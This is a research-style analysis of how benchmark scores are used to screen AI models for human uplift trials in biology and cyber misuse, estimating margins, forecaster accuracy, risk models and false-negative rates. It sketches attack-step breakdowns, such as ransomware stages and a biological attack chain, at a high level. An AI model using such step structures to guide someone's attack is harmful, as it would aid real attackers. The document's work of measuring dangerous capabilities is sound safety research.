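The value of *z* depends on how much risk the developer accepts. If the developer accepts a 5% chance that a model exactly at the lowered cut-off would reach 50% in a thorough run, *z* is 1.645. The margin is then 29 points, and the cut-off for cheap runs is 21%.

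Suppose 25 models score 12%, 14%, 16% and so on up to 60% in a cheap test run. A model counts as missed if it would reach 50% in a thorough run but never gets a trial.

| Cut-off for cheap runs | Chance that a model at the cut-off would reach 50% | Models sent to a trial | Expected number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no margin) | – | 6 | 5.8 |
| 38% | 50% | 12 | 1.8 |
| 29% | 19% | 16 | 0.5 |
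| 25% | 10% | 18 | 0.2 |
| 21% | 5% | 20 | 0.1 |

The first part of the margin is worth the extra trials. Lowering the cut-off from 50% to 38% takes six more trials and catches about four more models. Lowering it from 25% to 21% takes two more trials and catches about 0.15 of a model, or one model for every 13 or 14 trials. If each trial cost $1.9 million, as the Active Site trial did, catching one more model in this lower range would cost roughly $26 million.

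The developer would spend much less if it reran the benchmark thoroughly before paying for a trial. In March 2026, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500. The developer could rerun the 14 models that scored from 22% to 48% for about $49,000, then hold trials only for those that reached 50%. This would reduce the expected number of trials from 20 to about 12 and miss no more models than using the 21% cut-off alone.

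The right margin depends heavily on the benchmark. With the gains measured on SWE-Bench Pro, the 5% margin would be less than one point, and the developer could safely clear the model that scored 42%. The margin is also uncertain, because six models aren't enough to estimate a standard deviation well. If the true standard deviation for Humanity's Last Exam were 15 instead of 10.4, the margin would be 37 points. A developer should therefore measure the gain on its own benchmark and do so again for each new generation of models.

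A thorough test run shows what a model can do with a lot of help, but participants in human trials often use models badly. A thorough run therefore won't necessarily bring the score closer to a trial's result. Better elicitation should reduce false negatives, but it will probably also lead to more trials that find little uplift.

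## What forecasters and risk modellers infer from benchmark scores

Most models are never tested in a human trial, so forecasters and risk modellers have to infer from benchmark scores how a model would affect the people who use it. Those inferences are hard to check without trial results. The Active Site laboratory trial provided some, and before they came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them.

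### Predictions of the laboratory trial

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete all three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
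| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least accurate, with the biosecurity experts' medians in between, but the groups were small. The difference between the virologists' forecasts for the AI group and everyone else's was just short of statistically significant (P = 0.065).

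The forecast for the AI group was clearly too high. A true completion rate of 27% would have produced about 21 successes among 77 people, but only four succeeded. The evidence against the forecast for the internet group is weaker, because a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

For a developer deciding whether a model is dangerous, how much AI raises the completion rate matters more than the rate itself, and the virologists' forecasts of that increase appear more accurate. Their medians imply that AI multiplies the completion rate by about 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters and 2.25 for the whole sample, although the ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individuals expected. In the trial's combined analysis of all five tasks, the multiplier was about 1.4. The virologists' main mistake may have been to overestimate novices, perhaps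 because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

### Changed minds and the next trial

Respondents also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

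A small change seems reasonable. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so much of the risk may not involve novices using AI. The middle half of the original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range that one trial could hardly resolve. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but respondents had seen each other's forecasts by then, so their closer agreement doesn't show that the estimates became more accurate.

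If a future laboratory trial found that 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would roughly double, to 0.7%.

Respondents didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These figures look low, since the later review of the cloning task found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held novices back. Half of the respondents put the 2026 figure between 6% and 7.5%, a range equivalent to about one participant in a group of 77. They may have given too much weight to a single small trial after expecting too much from AI the first time. Nobody appears to have published a repeat trial that would test these forecasts.

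If the 2030 forecast is right and the internet group is still at about 7%, a repeat trial of the same size would have only about a 15% chance of finding a significant difference, by the standard power formula.

### Turning a score into a probability

Risk modellers split the judgement into smaller parts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the yearly harm from one type of attack as follows:

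expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Risk modellers divide the probability of a successful attack into the steps an attacker must complete, and choose the most relevant benchmark for each step. Experts then take a task from that benchmark and suppose it is the hardest one a model can solve more than nine times in ten. They estimate how likely an attacker with full access to that model would be to complete the step. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which links performance on the benchmark to the probability of completing the step.

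Murray and colleagues acknowledge that uplift trials and red-teaming give more comprehensive evidence than benchmarks. They use benchmarks because these are cheap to run on many models and let experts consider models that don't exist yet.

An overlapping team applied the method to nine types of cyber attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used Cybench and BountyBench, which consists of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. For a ransomware attack on a small business, their most likely values for the steps were:

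| Step | Benchmark | No AI | Best AI in October 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | BountyBench | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running the attacker's code | BountyBench | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining wider access rights | BountyBench | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Reaching other machines | Cybench | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Locking the victim's files | Cybench | 80% | 82% | 84% |
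| Four other steps combined | None | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| **All steps multiplied** | | **6.4%** | **10%** | **13%** |

(The last two rows are a simplified calculation that holds the four other steps at their values without AI. Murray and colleagues simulate the full range of estimates instead.)

To get the 66% in the first row, the team started from the best agent's score on BountyBench, 12.5%. They used a difficulty ranking made largely by a language model to convert this score into a single task at the limit of the agent's ability. They then asked how often attackers would get into the network with an AI that could solve tasks up to that level.

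To answer that question, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security specialists with different backgrounds, and a human specialist checked the answers for implausible values. The team estimated the figures without AI from incident reports, surveys and similar sources, and another specialist reviewed those estimates. None of the numbers in the table come from an experiment in which people attempted attacks with or without AI.

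Nine of the 43 human experts the team approached also made estimates for this scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the total increase in harm could be more than ten times as large as the simulated one. The other eight scenarios have only simulated estimates of AI's effect.

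The benchmarks also correspond only loosely to the steps they are used to estimate. Murray and colleagues say that neither benchmark is a good match for the step of reaching other machines. They even use Cybench to estimate how often victims pay the ransom, because its cryptography tasks might indicate how well the attacker can lock files. By July 2026, AI models had solved about 93% of Cybench, so the last column already nearly applies to the two Cybench steps, and further progress can hardly change the estimates for those steps in this risk model.

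The uncertainty is larger than the estimated effect. With the best AI of October 2025, the simulated probability of a successful attack ranged from 0.4% to 15%, which includes the 6.4% estimated without AI.

### Checking the models against reality

In one small test of the methodology, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This shows that the reviewer was reading critically, but not that the other nine probabilities were right. The team points out that human and simulated experts could likewise agree and both be wrong.

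They hope to register predictions for cyber uplift trials before the results are known. This would be the most direct test, but the trials may be too small to detect the predicted effects. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 1,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 66%, and RAND's cyber trial had 157 participants in total.

Some predictions might be testable against crime data instead. One of the ransomware models predicts that attackers will make substantially more attempts once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and security companies should be able to detect an increase of that size. That increase would be hard to attribute to AI, because defences and criminals' methods also keep changing.

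### Which tests are worth mapping

A risk model also needs a benchmark that still distinguishes between models. Anterola and colleagues looked for risk-relevant tests that models hadn't saturated and that had support beyond a single company. In biology, they also compared each test with a six-stage chain from planning an attack to avoiding detection.

| Test | Room for higher scores | Independent validation | Stages covered |
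|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Yes | Yes | 1 of 6 |
| Long-form threat questions | No | Yes | 1 of 6 |
| ProtocolQA, open answers | Little | Yes | 3 of 6 |
| OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench | Yes | Partial | 2 of 6 |
| Anthropic's sequence-design test | Yes | Partial | 1 of 6 |
| Anthropic's uplift trials | Not a benchmark | Partial | 5 of 6 |

No biology test met all the requirements. Saying that Anthropic's uplift trials covered five of the six stages also overstates their scope, because participants in its protocol trial only wrote a plan for laboratory work.

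Anterola and colleagues found in July 2026 that AISI's 32-step cyber range, The Last Ones, tests a whole attack and still left models room to improve, although nobody outside AISI had replicated the results. That room was already shrinking, because Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts.

One proposal is to apply stronger safeguards to any model whose completion rate on the cyber range is statistically distinguishable from zero, with a single success being enough. False positives from small differences are therefore unlikely to matter, but the rule can easily miss a weaker model. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time would fail all of ten attempts about 60% of the time, and an attacker could keep trying.

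### When only the knowledge steps improve

Anterola and colleagues use the chain to explain why high biology scores might not mean high risk. The probability of completing the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each assuming that the earlier ones succeeded:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

Suppose an attack has two knowledge steps with a 50% chance of success each and two practical steps with a 5% chance each. The whole attack succeeds about once in 1,600 attempts. If AI makes both knowledge steps certain, it succeeds once in 400. After that, better knowledge can't raise the success rate, however high the benchmark scores go.

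But AI has still made the attack four times as likely to succeed. Doubling the chance of success at both practical steps would have had the same effect. The low probabilities at the practical steps keep the total low, but they don't reduce the uplift measured as a ratio, which depends on how much room the knowledge steps had to improve.

Novices' results with AI help may still have room to improve after models saturate a benchmark. In the Active Site trial's cloning task, about half of the novices who requested materials with AI's help had no workable plan, although the models had beaten experts on virology questions.

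Anterola and colleagues caution that a risk model with only one route through a practical step will underestimate the risk, because an attacker may have several routes and needs only one to work. Three independent routes with a 5% chance each, for example, give a combined chance of about 14%. Anterola and colleagues also caution that the practical barriers may be weakening as laboratory automation improves and AI agents begin to guide people's work through smart glasses.

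The biggest limitation is that sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for researchers to compare the estimated probabilities with real success rates. Anterola and colleagues therefore use their biology model as a guide to what researchers should measure and don't calculate a risk from it. In cyber, researchers at least have incident reports and results from cyber ranges.

### What practitioners say about uplift trials

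More trials would replace some of these guesses with measurements, but a trial's result may not apply to other models or people. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (an RCT is a randomised controlled trial), Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them in July and August 2025. The 16 studies they discussed covered several fields, most often biology, and had a median of 110 participants.

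A study can test only a few of the ways someone might do harm. One interviewee pointed out that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. Researchers also can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and persistence may be very different.

People's skill with AI changes too. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for a complete beginner, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use the tools. A trial measures what people can do with a model now, but a developer deciding whether to release the model needs to know what people could do with it over the next few years. This difference matters most for open models, which people can keep using indefinitely.

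The model can also change during the study. One team preparing a cyber experiment found that a model refused more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Participants in the control group may also use AI secretly, or unintentionally as companies build it into ordinary software. Either kind of use would make the measured uplift too small.

Each repeat of a trial needs new participants, who will probably have more experience with AI than the last group. If a later trial finds more uplift, some of the increase may come from the participants' experience rather than a better model.

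Several of these problems have practical remedies. Developers could guarantee access to a fixed version of a model for the length of a study, and researchers could measure participants' skill with AI beforehand and monitor the control group. Paskov and colleagues also report a suggestion to ask specialists, before a study starts, how well its tasks represent the real threat. Researchers could use the same survey to test predictions from benchmarks by showing the models' scores to only some forecasters. If the scores didn't improve the forecasts, that would be a good reason to rely less on scores when deciding which models to test with people.

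## What false-negative rate the paired results imply

Nobody appears to have published an empirical estimate of how often a benchmark screen misses dangerous models in biology or cyber. The only way to get one is to count the misses in the published paired results. There are very few, but this is weaker evidence of a low miss rate than it seems, because there are few results and researchers have rarely run trials on models that a screen would clear.

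The closest published work is theoretical. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, describe a set of tests by its sensitivity *r*, which can differ between levels of danger. If a model's true danger level is *y* and the threshold is *T*, the chance that the tests fail to notice the crossing is

exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), integrated from *T* to *y*

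With a constant sensitivity of 1, the tests would miss 37% of models one unit past the threshold and 5% of those three units past it. A test's false-negative rate therefore depends on how dangerous the models are, and it is highest for those just past the threshold.

Bova and colleagues looked at two sets of real evaluations and concluded that it is "challenging to infer" *r* from them. One reason is that their formula assumes tests never produce false positives, but real tests do.

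### Two rates that are easy to confuse

The false-negative rate counts misses as a share of all dangerous models, while the false omission rate counts them as a share of all cleared models. With FN for false negatives, TP for true positives and TN for true negatives:

false-negative rate = FN / (FN + TP)

false omission rate = FN / (FN + TN)

Suppose a screen flags 20 of 100 models, and 10 of the 20 are dangerous. Of the 80 it clears, 5 are dangerous. The false-negative rate is 5/15, or 33%, while the false omission rate is 5/80, or 6%. A developer could truthfully say that 94% of the cleared models were safe, although the screen missed a third of the dangerous ones.

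A government that wants to know what share of dangerous models the screen clears needs the false-negative rate. A developer deciding whether to release a cleared model cares more about the false omission rate, which is the share of cleared models that are dangerous. Trials of cleared models are enough to estimate the false omission rate, but estimating the false-negative rate also requires counting the dangerous models among those the screen flagged.

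### Sorting the biology results

To sort the published results, one has to decide which ones count as dangerous. One option counts any statistically significant uplift. Another counts any result where people with the model did at least twice as well as people without it, whatever the P value. The strictest option counts a model only if experts judged that a plan made with it could work.

The table applies these definitions to the biology results, using the average expert score on VCT as the cut-off. Several of the ratios come from the review of uplift studies in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026).

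| Model | Expert-level cut-off | Significant uplift? | Uplift ratios | Viable plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Cleared | No | 1.15 | – |
| RAND's two models from 2023 | Cleared | No | 0.94 | No |
| Llama 3 | Cleared | No | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Flagged | Yes in one trial, no in another | 2.1, 1.5, 1.32 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Flagged | No | 1.7 | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | Flagged | Yes | 2.5, 1.82 | – |
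| Mid-2025 models, mixed | Flagged | Yes at a desk, no in the laboratory | about 3.5, 0.79 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Flagged | – | 1.97 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Flagged | – | – | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Flagged | Yes | 1.7 or 2.4 | No |
| Beam and Kimi K3 | Flagged | – | – | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flagged | – | – | No |

(A dash means that the trial didn't measure this or that no figure is available.)

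Some of these entries are inferences. None of the three cleared results includes a VCT score, but those models would probably have scored below the experts. The mid-2025 models and the three earliest Claude models would probably have scored above the experts. The ratio for Mythos Preview is uncertain because outside readings of Anthropic's chart differ on the control group's score, which is 0.27 in *Section 2* and 0.37 in another reading. If the model's users scored 0.64, the ratio is 2.4 using the first figure and 1.7 using the second.

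The Los Alamos pilot isn't in the table because it can't be paired with a benchmark score for o1. Its first-attempt results would count as a threefold uplift, although the difference was only two people.

Sonnet 3.7 is the best example of how unstable these labels are. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, Anthropic twice ran a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. People using Sonnet 3.7 did 2.1 times as well as the control group in one trial, a significant difference, and 1.5 times as well in the other, which wasn't significant. In the virus-protocol trial the ratio was 1.32. Zhang warns that trial results are sensitive to who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they do, and chance also matters a lot in groups this small.

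Models like this could go in either cell, so the counts below are ranges. The low end of the range for dangerous models includes only models whose relevant results all meet the definition, and the high end includes any model with at least one relevant result that does.

| Definition of dangerous | Flagged and dangerous | Cleared but dangerous | Flagged but not dangerous | Cleared and not dangerous |
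|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant uplift | 2 to 4 | 0 | 1 to 3 | 3 |
| At least twofold uplift | 0 to 4 | 0 | 2 to 6 | 2 |
| A viable plan | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The screen missed no dangerous models under any definition. However, no model counts as dangerous under the strictest definition, and possibly none does under the twofold one. In that case the false-negative rate is undefined (zero divided by zero), and the results don't show how well the screen would catch a dangerous model.

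A stricter ratio would have the same effect. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing trials around the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and give fivefold as an example. No result in the table reaches fivefold uplift.

Ratios are also unreliable when the control group does very poorly. If nobody without the model succeeds, one success with it makes the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model lets people do something they couldn't do at all. In a trial with ten people per group, it could just as well mean that one participant was unusually talented.

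### Other cut-offs

False negatives appear once the cut-off changes. The next table uses the most generous count of significant results, under which Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, the mid-2025 models and Mythos Preview all count as dangerous.

| Cut-off | Dangerous and flagged | Dangerous but cleared | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT score of 0.221 (expert average) | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| VCT score of 0.50 | 1 | 3 | 75% |
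| Anthropic's lower threshold (Claude models only) | 2 | 1 | 33% |

The 0.50 cut-off is arbitrary, but it shows that the absence of misses depends on a low cut-off. Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 scored at most 0.429 on VCT, and the mid-2025 models probably scored below 0.50, so only Mythos Preview would have exceeded it.

The last row uses the developer's own decision in place of a benchmark score. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic first declared its lower threshold crossed with Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution. Sonnet 3.7 came out earlier, so Anthropic had in effect cleared a model that had produced a significant 2.1-fold uplift in one of its own trials. This is the closest the biology results come to a miss, but Anthropic had human results as well as benchmark scores, so it isn't really a failure of an automated screen. The company could also reasonably argue that doubling the score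 of a flawed plan isn't "significant help" with a weapon.

One could make a similar case about Google's models, with two caveats. Google judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro was below the company's biology threshold, according to Anterola and colleagues. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had handled about a third of the messages in the desk trial that found a roughly 3.5-fold uplift. Participants in that trial switched between models, so the uplift can't be attributed to Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Google's threshold also concerns severe harm rather than correct answers to biology questions.

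A cut-off can also be ambiguous when it covers more than one test. A screen that flagged models for scoring above 0.80 on at least one of Anthropic's long-form virology tasks would have flagged both Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5, but it would have cleared them if it required that score on both tasks.

### The cyber results

For cyber, the best available cut-off is the one Anterola and colleagues propose, which flags any model that completes AISI's 32-step range at least once. They report that no model from before 2026 had done so. The rule would therefore not have flagged any model in the published randomised cyber trials, or Llama 3, which Meta tested without random assignment.

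Llama 3 and the models in RAND's trial produced no significant uplift in completion, so they count as true negatives. But in the small *Script Kiddie Uplift* study, novices got significantly further with code written by mid-2025 models. If that result counts as dangerous, the screen missed the only dangerous result in the set, and its false-negative rate is 100%. The study's second analysis found no clear difference, and if that analysis is better, the set contains no dangerous results and the rate is undefined.

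The paired results imply a false-negative rate of 0% in biology with an expert-level cut-off and 100% in cyber with the range rule, but neither number is a useful estimate.

Claude Opus 4.6 is a more worrying case than the mid-2025 models. It failed to complete the range in all ten attempts, so the rule clears it. Yet in RAND's re-run, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 working as agents solved even the chains that almost no human participant had finished. No novices took part, so this isn't a paired result. But if a trial found that most novices could solve those chains with Opus 4.6, the model would be a clear false negative for this rule.

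Anterola and colleagues list a success rate below 5% for several models that never completed the range, based on 10 or 15 attempts each. An evaluator would need 59 failures in a row to show a rate below 5% with the usual 95% confidence. Ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, and 15 failures with up to 18%.

### What no misses among a few models can show

The same calculation gives an upper limit on the false-negative rate. If a screen misses a share *f* of dangerous models, the chance that it catches all of *n* dangerous models is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *f* that makes this chance 5%:

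upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Dangerous models, all flagged | 95% upper bound on the false-negative rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

Under the significance definition, the biology results contain two to four dangerous models and no misses, so the upper bound on the false-negative rate is between 53% and 78%. A screen that misses half of all dangerous models could have produced these results. The screen also cleared three models, none of them dangerous, so the same formula gives an upper bound of 63% on the false omission rate, the share of cleared models that are dangerous.

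These bounds are too optimistic because the formula makes three assumptions that don't hold for the published results. It assumes that the models are independent, that researchers would have been just as likely to find a dangerous model if the screen had cleared it, and that every trial gave the right answer.

### Models from one family

Three of the four dangerous results in the most generous count come from Claude models, and the fourth comes from a mixture of models that included two of the same three. Successive models from one developer share much of their training data and methods. If VCT happens to measure something that makes Claude models helpful, it will probably do so for the next Claude model too. It might still fail for a model that another developer trained differently, such as one that is weak at virology questions but very good at guiding a beginner through a procedure.

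A standard correction for related cases gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the correlation between models is ρ, *n* models provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If we guess that ρ is 0.5, four models count as 1.6 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 53% to about 85%.

Testing more Claude models would add little. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of them would provide only as much evidence as two independent models, so the bound would never fall below 78%. One trial of a dangerous model from a different developer would provide much more evidence than a trial of the next Claude model.

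### Models that never get a trial

The most serious problem is verification bias, which arises when the result of an initial test determines who gets the more accurate one. Medical researchers face it when only patients with a positive screening result have a biopsy. Nobody finds the cancers that the screen missed, so its false-negative rate looks lower than it is.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of 100 models, nobody knows how many of the cleared models are dangerous. The screen flags 20 models, and trials show that 10 of these are dangerous. The developer also tests 4 of the 80 cleared models and finds none dangerous. All 10 of the dangerous models it has found were flagged, so someone who put *n* = 10 into the formula would report a false-negative rate of at most 26%.

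This would be a mistake, because the developer looked for dangerous models almost entirely among those the screen had flagged. Only the four trials of cleared models provide evidence about misses. With *n* = 4, up to 53% of the 80 cleared models, or about 42, could be dangerous. The false-negative rate could then be 42 / (42 + 10), or about 81%.

Lowering that limit takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 10 of the 80 are dangerous, the developer would have to run trials on 18 chosen at random and find none dangerous, and the false-negative rate could still be as high as 50%. Lowering the limit to 17% would require showing that no more than two are dangerous, which would take 50 such trials. At $1.9 million each, the cost of the Active Site trial, those 50 would cost $95 million.

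If the developer tests a random one in ten of the cleared models, each miss it finds stands for about ten. Suppose it tests 8 of the 80 and one is dangerous. It would estimate 10 misses among 20 dangerous models, a false-negative rate of 50%. This estimate would be very rough, but its errors wouldn't systematically favour the screen. The developer could improve it by testing a larger share of the models just below the cut-off, where misses are most likely, and giving each miss found there a smaller weight.

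The trials of cleared models all used weak models from 2023 and 2024, so they are far from a random sample of the models a screen might clear today, which include small open models trained on the output of much stronger ones. Amazon and OpenAI cleared two more recent models, Nova Premier and gpt-oss, after assessments involving people, but there is no published uplift ratio for either that could go in the table.

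### Trials that miss the danger

A trial of a cleared model is useful only if it is likely to detect a dangerous effect. Suppose the developer in the example used trials with the 36% power that Hong and colleagues calculated for a doubling of the odds. Each trial would miss an effect of that size 64% of the time. Even if all 80 cleared models had that effect, four trials would all miss it 17% of the time (0.64⁴). So the developer couldn't rule out that every cleared model was dangerous, and the upper limit on the false-negative rate would rise from 81% to 89%.

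Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety trials should have at least 95% power. By the standard formula, a trial with that power would need about 550 people per group to detect a doubling of the odds of completion from the rate Active Site observed without AI. That is roughly seven times as many as took part in Active Site's trial. A trial would need far fewer people to detect a larger effect, or if it used a task that more people can complete.

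Even trials with high power can overstate the false-negative rate when most cleared models are harmless. Suppose again that 5 of the 80 cleared models are dangerous, so the true false-negative rate is 33%, and the developer tests all 100 models with 95% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each trial. About four of the 75 harmless cleared models will look dangerous by chance, nearly as many as the five that are dangerous. The measured false-negative rate would be about 46%. With 36% power, it would be about 58%. Repeating the trial for every cleared model that appears dangerous would remove most of these false alarms.

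When a result isn't significant, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect above a chosen size. The Active Site trial would rule out a fivefold effect on its main outcome but not a twofold one, since its interval for the ratio ended at 2.62. RAND's study of 2023 models would rule out even a twofold effect, because the upper end of its interval was 0.8 points above a control average of 3.52, a ratio of about 1.2. RAND's result is therefore a convincing true negative, at least for those models with their safeguards on.

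### False positives

With FP for false positives, the corresponding rates are:

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

share of flagged models that are harmless = FP / (FP + TP)

Under the significance definition, the biology results give a false-positive rate of 25% to 50%, and 20% to 60% of flagged models are harmless. If a model counts as dangerous only when experts judge a plan viable, all five flagged models with an expert verdict are false positives. These figures come from as few models as the false-negative counts, so they are just as unreliable.

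Some apparent false positives are probably dangerous models whose uplift an underpowered trial failed to detect. If ten flagged models each double people's odds of success and each gets a trial with 36% power, about four will show significant uplift and the other six will look like false positives. The developer might then conclude that the benchmark flags too many models and raise the cut-off. Some of the six would fall below it and become false negatives that nobody would test again.

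Bova and colleagues describe a related danger, in which developers facing a deadline dismiss early warnings as false positives and spend their effort justifying the dismissal. A simple safeguard would be for developers to raise a cut-off only after trials that could have detected the uplift in question.

### When the screen flags everything

A screen that flags every model has a false-negative rate of zero, but it also has a false-positive rate of 100% and saves no trials. In biology, an expert-level cut-off now comes close to flagging every model. In Reflection's November 2026 comparison, every model scored between 48.3% and 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where experts scored 31%. The comparison covered strong models, so a small or old one might still fall below the cut-off, but frontier models will predictably exceed it.

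In the example with five misses among 80 cleared models, flagging every model would find all 15 dangerous models instead of 10. Finding the other five would take 80 more trials, or 16 for each. At the Active Site trial's cost, that is about $30 million per extra dangerous model. A government might consider this a bargain if the danger were a pandemic, but there aren't enough trained teams to run that many trials.

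Developers often respond to a flag by adding safeguards instead of running a trial, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI also treated GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as High in biology. A false positive then leads to the inconvenience of unnecessary safeguards, which is a much smaller burden than a large trial, so a low cut-off is easier to justify.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a more informative screen than a single cut-off. They would use past trials to fit an equation that predicts uplift from several benchmark scores:

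predicted uplift = β₁ × score₁ + β₂ × score₂ + …

Each β is the change in uplift that goes with a one-point change in that benchmark. Developers would run a human trial when the prediction passed a set level, and occasionally as a spot check. The spot checks are the best part of the proposal because they would reveal misses among models with low predictions, if developers chose the models at random.

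The equation would be very hard to fit with the published data. It needs benchmarks on which models still get different scores, and Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview omits the tests that Opus 4.5 had saturated. Only about a dozen uplift ratios have been published in biology, and they come from six kinds of task. Opus 4's ratio was 2.5 on one task and 1.82 on another, so anyone fitting the equation could easily mistake a difference between tasks for a difference between models.
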